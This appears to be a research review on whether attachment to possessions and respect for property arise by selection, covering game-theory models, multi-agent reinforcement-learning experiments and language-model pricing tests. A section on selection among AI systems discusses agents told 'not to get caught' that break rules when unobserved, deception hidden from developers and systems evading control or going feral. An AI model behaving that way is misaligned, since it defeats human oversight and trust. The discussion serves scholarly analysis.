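| Attached (values it at 10) | Fights | −1 | Stays away | 4 |

The attached robot overvalues the battery, and a fight would leave it worse off on average. But B can see that A would fight, so B doesn't attack. Any valuation above six deters B in the same way. Even if some challengers attack regardless, the attached robot does better than the calculating one as long as those challengers make up less than four fifths of the total.

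This works only if B can tell the two kinds of holder apart. If it can't, it will attack whenever fewer than 80% of holders are attached. The attached holders then average −1 and the calculating ones 0, so attachment dies out. If more than 80% are attached, nobody attacks, and the few calculating holders are just as safe and can also accept good offers.

Deterrence explains why a holder would fight harder to keep something than its value warrants. It explains the high selling prices of the endowment effect only if the holder uses the same valuation for both fighting and selling. A robot could fight thieves as if its battery were worth ten deliveries but sell the battery for five.

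Eswaran and Neary (2013) raise a different problem in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*. In Gintis's model, the holder and the intruder choose equal effort, but we would expect holders to try harder if they were more attached to the prize.

### Hunters and thieves

Eswaran and Neary built a model in which the two sides can come to value the prize differently. Some people can produce something, such as by hunting a hare, and others can only try to take a share of the catch. Each side's share equals its share of the total effort the two put into the dispute. A person's fitness is the logarithm of what they consume, minus all the effort they spend. But people don't maximize fitness directly. They maximize a version of it in which the logarithm is multiplied by a number *v*, which is 1 if they value the hare at exactly what it contributes to fitness. Each person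 inherits one *v* for hares they caught and another for hares someone else caught, and natural selection acts on both.

Suppose first that nobody has to catch the hare and neither side has an advantage. Both values of *v* then settle at 2/3, so both sides undervalue the hare. This happens because a contestant who cares more provokes the other to try harder. If both valued the hare correctly, each would spend 1/2 a unit of effort to get half of it. At 2/3, each spends 1/3 of a unit and still gets half.

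When one of them has to hunt, undervaluing hares makes the hunter hunt too little, so selection lowers the hunter's valuation less than the thief's. If the catch grows with the square root of hunting effort and a thief always turns up, the hunter's *v* settles at about 0.87 and the thief's at about 0.65. The hunter puts 0.40 into the dispute, the thief puts in 0.35, and the hunter keeps 54% of the hare.

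Eswaran and Neary compare the two values of *v* to selling and buying prices. The gap between them resembles attachment, but even the hunter doesn't value the hare above its real worth. The thief also gets 46% of the hare, so the model describes the defence of possessions much better than respect for them.

Possession alone can also lead the holder to value a thing more than the challenger does, if possession makes the thing easier to keep. Suppose nobody hunts, but each unit of the holder's effort counts as much as four of the challenger's. The holder's valuation then settles at about 0.77 and the challenger's at about 0.59, and the holder keeps 70%. Eswaran and Neary say that possessors put more effort into such disputes than challengers do, but their equations imply the opposite in this version. The holder puts in 0.23 and the challenger 0.41, so the holder keeps more only because its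 effort counts for more.

They also tested what happens if a hunter can value hares differently when hunting and when fighting over them. The hunter then values hares correctly while hunting, and in a dispute hunter and thief value the hare equally, unless possession gives the hunter an advantage. So the hunter's attachment came from using one valuation for both purposes. Eswaran and Neary reply that this result depends on the logarithm. When they used a square root instead, the gap between the hunter's and thief's valuations reappeared in their numerical results. It also reappears if work makes the product easier to defend.

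As evidence, they cite experiments in which one person divides money with a passive partner. People give away about 20% of money they were handed, but almost nothing if they earned it, and they give more if the partner earned it. This fits the model, but it fits equally well with an ordinary belief that people deserve what they work for. Digger wasps are a better example, because they are unlikely to have beliefs about what anyone deserves. How hard a wasp defends a burrow depends on how much prey it put there itself, rather than on how much the burrow contains.

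### Driving a harder bargain

Attachment can also be useful to people who never fight. In *Learning to Like What You Have*, Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003) consider two groups that own different goods and whose members meet in pairs to barter. Everyone does best on a mixture of the two goods. Each pair agrees on the **Nash bargaining solution**, the division that maximizes the product of the two people's gains from trading, with each gain measured by that person's own preferences.

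Suppose a fisher has a basket of fish and a farmer has a basket of grain. Each person's fitness is the square root of the fraction of the fish they eat plus the square root of the fraction of the grain they eat. Without trade, each has a fitness of 1. If they swap half a basket each, both have a fitness of about 1.41.

Now let the fisher be attached to fish, so that a full basket of their own feels worth an extra 0.2, and half a basket an extra 0.1. Walking away now seems less bad to the fisher, so the farmer has to offer more. The fisher keeps 60% of the fish and still gets 47% of the grain. The table shows how a person's fitness depends on who is attached:

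| | Partner not attached | Partner attached |
|---|---|---|
| **Not attached** | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| **Attached** | 1.46 | 1.40 |

An agent does better if it is attached to its possessions, whatever its partner is like. But if both agents are attached, each swaps only a little over a third of a basket, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither were attached. Selection can therefore spread a bias that makes the whole population poorer.

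Huck and colleagues proved that a small attachment to possessions gives higher fitness than none for a broad class of fitness functions, and that a population without any attachment is unstable. People who prefer what they don't own die out. Huck and colleagues couldn't prove in general that a population settles at a particular level of attachment. Carmichael and MacLeod (1998) reached a similar result in *Fair Territory*, where successful bargainers show both loss aversion and an endowment effect.

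Unlike deterrence, this explanation directly predicts high selling prices. But our ancestors may not have bargained enough for it to matter. In *The Endowment Effect and the Origin of Private Property*, Gintis (2008) argues that they didn't, because for most of human evolution no institutions protected property rights that people could exchange. Huck and colleagues point out that barter doesn't need such institutions. In "silent trade", one group leaves goods at the edge of its territory, and another group leaves something beside them. If the first group is satisfied, it takes the offer and goes. If not, it leaves both piles, and the second group can add to its offer or withdraw it.

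That answers the claim that barter was impossible, but it doesn't show that barter was common early enough to shape human nature. The great apes are a bigger problem for the bargaining models, because they show the effect with food but have no history of barter that could have produced it.

### Explanations that don't need an audience

Jones and Brosnan (2008), writing for lawyers in *Law, Biology, and Property*, start from the opposite assumption, that trade was too dangerous to be worthwhile. Suppose an animal holds food worth 10 and could exchange it for food worth 12. If the other animal might run off with both, the trade is worthwhile only when the chance of completing it is above 83%. Where partners were less reliable than that, an animal that always kept its food would do better than one that always traded.

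An animal that could estimate the risk would do better still, since it would trade with reliable partners and refuse the rest. Brosnan and Jones think selection instead favored a simple tendency to discount what others offer, which people still have although courts and shops have made most exchanges safe. They call this "time-shifted rationality", because a choice that is irrational today would have been sensible in the past. On this account, attachment is a rule of thumb that stands in for estimating the risk, so an agent that can estimate it doesn't need the rule.

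Attachment might correct another mistake. In *The Endowment Effect as a Blessing*, Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2015) consider traders who each know how good their own item is but not how good the other's is. Suppose items are worth anything from 1 to 5 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to the other trader. Sensible traders offer only items that they value at 3 or less. On average, these items are worth 2 to their owners and 3 to whoever receives them.

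A naive trader forgets that people keep their best items, a mistake called the winner's curse. They expect to receive an average item, worth 3 to its owner and 4.5 to them, so they will give up things worth up to 4.5 to get it. But if they also overvalue their own things by half, something of theirs worth 3 seems worth 4.5. They therefore give up only things worth up to 3, as a sensible trader would.

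This works even if people can't see each other's biases. The two biases can also persist together for a long time, even if each does some harm outside trade. If children can inherit one bias from each parent, many of a perfectly rational newcomer's children will inherit only one of the two and trade badly. Frenkel and colleagues expect fully rational traders to take over only in the "ultra-long" run. An agent that understood from the start why people make the offers they do would never need the correction.

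### Commitment without the bias

In the models of Huck and colleagues and of Eswaran and Neary, as in the battery example, the inherited valuation works as a **commitment**. It fixes in advance how an agent will act, so others adjust to it. Eswaran and Neary compare it to hiring a representative who wants something slightly different from what you want, and letting everyone know. A seller, for example, might hire a negotiator who is known to be stubborn.

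Attachment works as a commitment only if others can see it. Frenkel and colleagues describe it as a standard result that biases of this kind can be stable only if others can observe them. Eswaran and Neary argue that faces and posture reveal how much people care. They cite the psychologist Paul Ekman, who found that fewer than a quarter of his subjects could produce anger or fear deliberately. If anger is hard to fake, an angry holder's threat is believable. Software that communicates in text can claim to be attached just as easily when it isn't, so B has no reason to believe the claim.

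A calculating agent could commit itself in other ways. If A will meet the same challengers again, it can fight now to protect its reputation, but that works only if others learn what it did. If someone can enforce a contract, A could deposit five deliveries' worth of credit with the depot's computer, which would keep the credit if A ever surrendered the battery to an attacker. A would still lose 1 on average by fighting, but it would now lose 5 by surrendering, so it would fight. B, knowing this, would stay away. The contract could still let A sell the battery whenever it liked.

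A could also rewrite its own program so that it always fights takers, without changing what it thinks the battery is worth. As long as B could check that A was really running the new program, A would have the advantage of attachment in a fight and none of the disadvantages in a trade. Similarly, a bargainer that could prove it would never accept less than a certain price wouldn't need to feel that the item was worth that much.

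Commitment doesn't always favor the holder, though. If B commits first to attacking at any cost, A's best response is to let go. Attachment does favor the holder, because one can be attached only to something one already has. Contracts and programs favor whoever commits first, which will often be the holder but could be a challenger that planned ahead.

So we should expect attachment mainly in agents that have rivals, reveal their dispositions to others, and have no easier way to make binding commitments. Animals fit this description well. A capable AI system might have easier ways to commit itself, and its developers may have no reason to build in the bias. But it could still acquire the bias if the process that produced it resembled natural selection.

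### Breeding or natural selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that the copies inherit the differences. AI systems already differ, and developers copy the ones that succeed. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to determine which systems spread, and the most successful systems to be selfish.

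Hendrycks's main example is the constraints that people put on an AI agent. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law. It may rarely do so, but it does better when it can profit from breaking the law without getting caught, so more companies copy it. Hendrycks thinks that even if some developers build agents with firm constraints, others will build agents that outcompete them.

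If this is right, it matters more for respect for others' possessions than for attachment to one's own. "Leave alone what others hold" is also a constraint, and an agent that follows it only when watched has more options than one that always follows it. An agent that overvalues its own servers has no such advantage, because it will turn down profitable offers for them.

*Selfish* also has a broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. By that definition, an AI system is selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, even if it has no idea of "mine".

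Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may satisfy the minimal conditions for natural selection and still work very differently from evolution in the wild. Wild evolution usually proceeds by small, undirected changes passed from parents to offspring, whereas engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from their competitors. Above all, people choose which AI systems to copy, which makes AI development more like dog breeding. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce.

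Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People breed some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But they think development is moving towards the second. Boudry answers them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and much of the disagreement concerns three points:

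| Müller and colleagues' objection | Boudry's reply |
|---|---|
| Farmers select animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't affect control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which does. | Chess programs have become far better than people without becoming harder to control. |
| Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so nobody controls what spreads. | Thousands of separate breeders produced dogs and crops. Many people with different aims are still not blind selection. |
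| Models already show deceptive abilities, which prevent selectors from telling which systems are safe. | Apparent deception mostly comes from imitating human stories, and companies train it away when they find it. |

The second reply is persuasive, though limited, and the other two are weaker. A chess program can only choose moves on a board, so its obedience is little evidence of how systems that can use money and run other programs will behave. And companies can train away only the deception they notice. If they miss some, their training will favor the kinds that are hardest to detect. Müller and colleagues make the same point about containing escaped systems. They argue that any imperfect method of control favors systems that can evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

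The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of their examples, shows how close the two scenarios can be. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. This resembles evolution in the wild in that the agents help to improve their own code, but as Boudry notes, their success depends on how well they do on programming tests that people chose. Those tests don't reward an agent for holding on to anything. In Tierra, a much older simulation, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no person decides which survive. It has produced parasites, including some that live on other parasites.

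Whether selection builds in attachment depends more on what the agents have to do to succeed than on who selects them. People selecting for helpful assistants will discard one that refuses to give up computing time when its user needs it elsewhere. But suppose a company sells goods through automated negotiators and repeatedly copies the one that gets the best prices. If the buyers' software can learn how stubborn each negotiator is, selection works as it does in the barter between the fisher and the farmer. The company might end up with negotiators that overvalue whatever they are selling, even though people controlled every step and nobody asked for that trait.

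## Do learning agents divide up resources when nobody tells them to?

A company's automated negotiators would probably start from software trained on human text, so any attachment they showed might come partly from people. Other agents learn without human text, through **reinforcement learning**. Such a program begins by acting more or less at random and receives a number, its reward, that depends on what happens. It gradually favors the actions that have brought it more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn in the same world, so each has to keep adapting as the others change.

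If such agents start to guard things or leave one another's things alone, they can't have copied this from people, so they are the cleanest test of the view that property is a human quirk. But people still design the agents' world, including what the agents can do in it and what earns a reward, so the designers may have built in a division that seems to emerge on its own.

### Guarding a patch of apples

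In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 agents in a simulated orchard. Each had its own neural network and earned a reward for every apple it picked. A bare spot with at least five apples nearby had a 10% chance of growing a new apple at each step. With one or two nearby the chance was 1%, and with none the spot stayed bare until the orchard was reset after 1,000 steps. An agent with a patch to itself would therefore do best to leave some apples unpicked, but in a shared patch the others would probably take whatever it left.

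The agents could also fire a beam that removed anyone it hit from the orchard for 25 steps. Firing it earned nothing and took a little time away from picking, so at first they learned not to fire it. They became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Then they discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. They fired more and more often, even when apples were plentiful, and the harvest recovered because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

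The researchers had to give an agent an advantage for it to have a chance of keeping others out of an area, so in another version only one of the 12 agents could fire the beam. It learned to stay in one part of the orchard and drive the others away. It kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more than the others, which mostly stripped the rest of the orchard. The researchers had not rewarded it for staying in one place or keeping others out.

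This is good evidence that control and defence don't depend on human ancestry. It also fits Strassmann and Queller's point that an animal with sole control of a resource can use it sparingly. It isn't evidence that the other 11 agents respected the guard's control, because they had no beam and the guard could remove them whenever they came in.

Perolat and colleagues then armed all 12 agents and changed the layout. When walls enclosed regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out collected far more than the rest. Its lead was temporary if the regions were equally rich, but lasted if one region was richer. Learning first gave no such advantage when there were extra entrances or no walls. Like animals, the agents held territories where the gain from keeping others out outweighed the effort of defending them.

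### Trade with and without thieves

Unlike the guard in the orchard, agents that trade have to deal with each other as equals, and trade seems to require some sense of whose goods are whose. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues trained populations of 16 agents, ten of which took part in each round. Five of the ten were good at harvesting apples but got eight times as much reward for eating a banana. The other five were good at harvesting bananas but got more reward for eating apples.

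The agents learned to specialize and trade. Apples became cheaper where they were plentiful, and some agents became merchants, buying fruit in one region and selling it in another. But they didn't have to learn to leave each other's fruit alone, because theft was impossible. An agent could only post an offer, such as one apple for one banana. When two nearby agents had compatible offers, the environment swapped the fruit in a single step. Because the environment enforced ownership and trades perfectly, the experiment only tests what agents do once property exists.

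When Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with simple actions for dropping fruit or giving it away, trade didn't emerge. The agents tried these actions a few times and then almost stopped using them. An agent that drops an apple usually does best to pick it up again and eat it. If another agent takes it first, the agent that dropped it gets nothing in return.

Even with offers available, the agents could discover trade only if they had something to offer. In the standard version, they lost reward whenever they went 30 steps without eating, so they carried spare fruit. Without this penalty, they mostly harvested the fruit they liked to eat, held less than one of each kind on average, and hardly ever traded. Trade did emerge without the penalty when the agents could not harvest their favorite fruit, though more slowly. These agents ate almost everything at first, and began to carry spare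 fruit around when they began to trade. In both cases, agents kept a stock when it was useful, as the convergence view predicts.

Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got agents to trade by putting food down and picking it up. Four agents gathered fruit on one side of a grid and greens on the other. They received ten times as much reward for eating both foods together as for eating one alone. At night they were heavily penalized for being anywhere except around a campfire, so they spent each night close together with little to do.

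For a long time the agents waited for morning. Eventually they split into pairs and began to trade. Each agent stood one square from its partner and put down half a unit of food. If both had done so, they swapped places and each picked up what the other had left. The distance gave an agent time to take its food back if its partner tried to cheat.

To test this, the researchers took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat, either by grabbing the partner's food without offering any or by offering some and then taking it back. In every pair in four separate runs, the partner rescued its food. Losing half a unit reduced an agent's reward by only about 0.5, while a completed exchange added about 4.5. Guarding even a small offer makes that larger gain possible, because an agent that can take food without giving any in return has no reason to trade.

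The agents were worse at guarding against outsiders. The researchers steered a third agent towards each trading pair and managed to steal something from seven of the eight. Some pairs ignored the thief, while others refused to trade when it was close or stopped after the first theft. Each pair had therefore learned to defend against particular threats, but not against everyone who might take the food.

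In a fifth run, by contrast, two agents shared one fruit patch, a third gathered both foods for itself, and only the fourth had plenty of greens to trade. The fourth agent regularly left some greens on the ground for one of the fruit gatherers, then traded with the other while the first was collecting them. When the researchers stopped it from leaving the greens, the gatherer that usually collected them moved between the fourth agent and the other gatherer and disrupted their trade.

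Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which animals let others take food because it isn't worth defending. It seems more like appeasement, since the agent put the greens down before anyone had tried to take them. Neither description involves respect, because the agent that received the greens held back only as long as it kept getting them.

The campfire mattered because it made the same agents meet repeatedly. With a weaker penalty for darkness, they traded less. With no penalty, they sometimes dropped food they couldn't use but got almost nothing in return. Their fixed, slow rate of eating may also have helped, because it kept them from swallowing everything at once, which the agents in the fruit market did when nothing made them save.

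### Settling disputes by rank

Things other than possession can also settle a dispute. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents on a version of the hawk-dove game. An agent that fought while its opponent gave way gained 5, and the opponent lost 2. If both fought, each lost 10, and if neither did, each got 0. Before choosing, an agent could see only which opponent it faced.

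Nearly every population settled into a stable pecking order. In each pair, one agent usually fought and the other usually gave way. The order was arbitrary, with 248 different patterns of who dominated whom across the 300 populations. Only 17 of these patterns contained a loop, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

Rank prevents fights as effectively as possession does. If all the agents ignored rank and fought at the stable rate for these payoffs, about 38% of the time, each would lose an average of 0.77 per contest. With a clear order, the two agents in a contest gain an average of 1.5 each. But the lowest agent loses 2 every time, which is worse than having no order. It still does no better by fighting back, because it would lose 10 against an opponent that also fights. Under a rule based on possession, the same agent could expect to be the holder some of the time.

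The order also spread to agents that hadn't created it. Rachum and colleagues moved two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones. A median of 80% of the newcomers' relationships with one another then matched the old order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Experienced agents fought any lower-ranked newcomer that challenged them, so they enforced an arbitrary rule by following it. But each agent punished only challenges to itself, so this isn't third-party enforcement.

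A pecking order requires agents to recognize one another. The more the researchers scrambled the information about who the opponent was, the weaker the order became. A possession rule would have an advantage among strangers, but these agents had nothing to possess.

A later experiment found a similar result with only two agents. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained the agents to cross a grid without colliding. One learned to go straight to its goal, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Which agent got the better role depended on which happened to find the reward first. Once one agent always goes straight, the other does best to avoid it. The researchers had expected the agents to share the inconvenience equally because their positions were symmetrical.

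### When either the host or the visitor could win

Learning agents can also settle on a convention that isn't every agent's favorite. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, gave 24 agents a field of berries in five colors. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same color, and agents could replant unripe ones in any color. Each agent earned a reward of 2 for each berry of its favorite color and 1 for any other. The agents coordinated on a color, and some helped spread one that wasn't their favorite. They did this by trial and error, without planning ahead or reasoning about what the others expected, much as Hume's rowers might find a rhythm.

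To test whether such agents favor holders, we need an experiment in which they could equally well learn the reverse rule. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*. In each round of their simulation, every agent visited another and played a hawk-dove game with it. Agents learned separately how to behave as host and as visitor, so they could learn either the bourgeois rule, in which the host wins, or the reverse.

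Each agent learned by keeping a weight for every option, choosing options in proportion to their weights, and adding whatever it earned to the weight of the option it had chosen. An agent that started with weights of 1 for fighting and 1 for giving way, and then earned 1 by fighting, would have a two-thirds chance of fighting next time.

When agents visited one another at random and the payoffs were the same for hosts and visitors, about half the populations learned each rule, so being the host did not by itself favor either one. The convention view predicts this result, which counts against the idea that any learner will end up favoring whoever is already there.

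When agents could also learn whom to visit, the visitor usually won. In one example, an agent that fights gets 1 if the other gives way, and the one that gives way gets 0.2. A visitor therefore gets five times as much when the host gives way as when the visitor gives way to a host that fights, so visitors return to the hosts that give way. Those hosts learn to keep giving way, because they get nothing if they fight a visitor who is also fighting. When these hosts visit one another, they learn to fight as visitors, and the rule that visitors fight and hosts give way spreads to everyone else. The result was similar in populations of 20 and 2,000. Hosts won more often than visitors only when the payoffs strongly favored hosts.

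In the model of Kokko and colleagues, by contrast, populations that started out fighting hardly ever reached the reverse rule. The two models differ in what the loser gives up. In Kokko's model, a floater that wins keeps the holder's territory, and there are too few territories for everyone. In the simulation of Foley and colleagues, a host that gives way is still at home in the next round, so it loses less.

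Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behavior is probably widespread because holding a territory is valuable in itself, rather than because it is a convenient way to avoid fights. Their simulation supports the claim about fights better than the claim about value. It shows that avoiding fights doesn't by itself favor whoever holds the territory, but it leaves out the scarcity that would make a territory valuable, and they acknowledge that adding scarcity might change the result. The simulation also represented "host" and "visitor" only as two sets of weights, so possession couldn't stand out to the agents as it seems to stand out to people.

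### What the designers supplied

The experiments differ in how much of the division between "mine" and "yours" was there from the start:

| Experiment | What an agent could take from another | What could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Apples not yet picked | The beam, helped by walls in some versions |
| Johanson and colleagues | Nothing without a matching offer | The environment, which carried out the swap |
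| Garbus and Pollack | Food on the ground, but not food an agent was carrying | Reaching the food first |
| Rachum and colleagues | The better payoff in one contest | The opponent's identity |
| Reddi and Vinnicombe | The right of way | Which agent had learned to go straight |
| Foley and colleagues | The better payoff in one visit | Who was the host |

The agents in these experiments either carried things that others couldn't take or had nothing to carry, so none of them faced robot B's choice about whether to pull at robot A's battery. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about how agents defend resources than about whether they respect what others hold.

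Each agent also earned its own reward, and an apple counted toward it only if that agent picked it. This gave each agent a self-referring goal, in the sense used for the paperclip makers, so the designers had separated the agents' interests before training began. It would be informative to rerun the orchard with a reward for the total number of apples that all the agents picked.

The guarding might continue even if the agents shared a goal. Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of agents that used the beam. Any single agent did better by using it, so selfish agents would all end up doing so. But the group collected the most when seven agents didn't use the beam and the rest did. Agents with a shared goal might therefore still keep some of their number away from the apples, if they couldn't find a gentler way to prevent overpicking. An observer could mistake this for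 ownership, as with the paperclip makers' two piles of steel.

The agents also had limited abilities. Those in the orchard had networks with only two layers of 32 units, and the campfire agents needed up to four days of training before they traded reliably. When agents like these fail to trade or to respect possession, they may never have stumbled on the behavior, so their failures are weak evidence about an agent that can work out in advance how it would benefit from a rule. Their successes are more informative because they show that guarding a patch or an offer takes little reasoning.

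These experiments also provide little evidence about whether agents become attached to what they have. The fruit traders gave up their own produce readily, but an apple farmer earned 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. It would have gained from a one-for-one swap even if it had valued its own apples at seven times their worth. A fairer test would give the agent one of two fruits that earn the same reward, then offer to swap it for the other plus a small bonus.

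The traders did learn something that can look like attachment. In one version, an agent could either post an offer or accept someone else's. In all 14 experiments with this version, the growers of one fruit made all the offers, the growers of the other accepted them, and the average price moved in favor of those who made the offers. When apples and bananas were equally common, the banana growers, who made the offers, earned almost 1,500 per round, while the apple growers earned just over 1,000. A posted offer works a little like a stubborn negotiator's known minimum price. The banana growers got a better deal by posting offers, without having to value a banana more because it was theirs.

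## Do language models show attachment to possessions or respect for them?

Unlike the fruit traders, which learned to bargain with no human writing to copy, language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people. Companies then train them further to be useful assistants. If a language model sets a higher price for selling a mug than for buying one, it may only be repeating how people talk about their belongings. Its training text may also describe the mug experiments, including the answers people gave.

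In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) asked whether a model's human-like quirks are "imitated" or "reinvented". They tested GPT-3, an early language model, for five effects from psychology and found four. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and GPT-3 was less confident about such pairs. With months, however, it was more confident about neighboring pairs than distant ones. It also showed no anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate, even though it learned from human writing.

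A human bias that a model lacks is more informative than one it shares, because the model could have developed a shared bias either by imitating people or independently. A missing bias shows that the model didn't simply copy people, but it doesn't show how an agent that had never learned from people would behave. The further training may have removed the bias, or the question may have failed to bring it out.

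### Asking less to sell than to buy

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the reverse of attachment in language models, although systems trained on human writing should show attachment if it is a human quirk. They asked several openly available models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, to price everyday things such as a mug, a notebook, a USB drive and a raffle ticket. To get a selling price, they told the model that it had just received the item, brand new, and asked for the lowest price it would accept. To get a buying price, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the most it would pay. In the basic version, where the models answered for themselves and weren't told to play a person, every model's average selling price was lower than its average buying price.

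Tak and colleagues suspected that the models took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried two other ways of describing the sale. These are the average prices from Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers:

| What the prompt told the model | Price it asked for | Average |
|---|---|---|
| You have just received this item | Lowest selling price | $5.17 |
| You bought it but now want to get rid of it | Lowest selling price | $3.84 |
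| It was an unexpected gift, and someone wants to buy it | Lowest selling price | $4.13 |
| You do not own it | Highest buying price | $7.89 |

The wording of the sale explains only part of the gap between the model's buying and selling prices. The selling price was lower when the model was described as wanting to get rid of the item than when somebody wanted to buy a gift from it, but all three selling prices were well below the buying price.

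A rational agent wouldn't give these answers either, since wealth effects and trading costs would make its selling prices higher than its buying prices, not lower. If Qwen3-4B traded at its average prices, a dealer could sell it an item for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17 and keep $2.72 each time. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and correct pricing that loses money this way.

When offered simple gambles, the same model chose almost exactly as someone maximizing average winnings would, and it showed little sign of giving losses extra weight. A general inability to reason about money is therefore unlikely to explain its odd prices.

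Tak and colleagues suggest that companies train models to be so helpful that they name a fair price instead of a self-interested one. A generous trader would ask for less when selling and pay more when buying, so this could explain both prices. The models may instead be using shop prices when buying and second-hand prices when selling, even though the prompt describes the item as new.

The researchers also tried to induce emotions, either by telling the model to act sad or disgusted or by directly altering its internal activity. In people, sadness can reverse the endowment effect by lowering selling prices and raising buying prices. Qwen3-4B's buying price was higher than its selling price even without these interventions, and it stayed higher in every condition. With sadness added to its internal activity, for example, its selling price was $5.21 and its buying price was $9.95.

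These answers had no consequences for the model, which would never receive a mug or a dollar. Tak and colleagues print a transcript in which Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. Its reasoning concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because it couldn't receive money, but it then chose the $30. Prices from such a model are weak evidence about what it would do with something it could use, such as computing time. They are better evidence against simple imitation, because a model that copied the participants in the mug experiments would have set a higher price as a seller than as a buyer.

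### Holding money and losing it

Attachment might also show in how models spend money they already have. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested this in *Engineering Simplicity* as one of many changes to the instructions for an auction. Three bidders each learned what the prize was worth to them, from $0 to $49, and submitted a secret bid. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the prize was worth. For example, a bidder that values the prize at $30 but bids $27 will lose to a rival's bid of $28, when bidding $30 would have won the prize for $28.

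The bidders were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. With the ordinary instructions, they bid an average of $2.67 too little. When the instructions instead included some starting money for them and described any payment as coming out of "your endowment", they bid $3.40 too little.

The change is in the direction we would expect if the models had become reluctant to part with the money. But it's small, and after correcting for the number of prompts they had tried, Zhu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the change in the average size of the bidding errors was due to chance. They read the result differently, as the opposite of what simple loss aversion predicts, presumably because failing to win the prize could count as a loss too.

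Confusion may be a better explanation than attachment. Zhu and colleagues used the same kinds of wording in a task where the models ranked schools and the best strategy was again to be truthful. The endowment wording also made the models misreport their preferences more often in this task, although ranking schools honestly doesn't require giving anything up. The experiment also endowed the models with money, which people don't usually overvalue in this way because they hold it to spend it. All four models were old by September 2026. The researchers chose them because they still made mistakes, while more capable models left little room for a prompt to improve their performance.

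Loss aversion is the usual explanation for human attachment to possessions, although people who are more averse to losses don't reliably trade less. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested ten models for loss aversion, both in what they say about feelings and in what they choose. They asked the models, in the first person, how happy or unhappy they would be to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When models rated one outcome at a time, they usually rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −25. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally strongly.

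This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models had to choose between gambles. By a standard estimate, people accept an even chance of losing £10 only if they could win at least £22.50. For the models, this minimum win ranged from £8.80 to £15.90, where £10 would mean no loss aversion. The two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely gave similar answers in a version where they rated price changes for a stock they might turn out to own.

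One of the ten models was a version of Llama 3.1 without assistant training. It also favored gains, with typical ratings of +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary, but it suggests that at least part of the asymmetry comes from the text models are first trained on. If so, a model can behave differently from people because of what people write. A model's lack of a human bias would then be weaker evidence that it is independent of us than it first appears.

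### Playing a person who owns something

In all these experiments, the model answered as itself or as a bidder. When a model plays a particular person, its answers are instead evidence of what it has read about people of that kind. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, had ChatGPT 3.5 play members of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Aché, a hunter-gatherer people in Paraguay. A program searched the web for information on each society, and a language model turned the results into a cultural profile. ChatGPT then had to respond as a typical member with that society's preferences.

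Most of the work concerned games in which one player divides money with another, and the researchers repeated each of those tasks 100 times. For the endowment effect, they report only one example, in which the simulated Aché received a guava fruit and refused to exchange it for palm pith. One refusal doesn't show attachment, since a person who preferred guava would also refuse. Even a hundred refusals would mainly test the profile, and the researchers acknowledge that their profiles came mostly from outsiders' writings. They offer the method as a way to try out experiments before running them with people.

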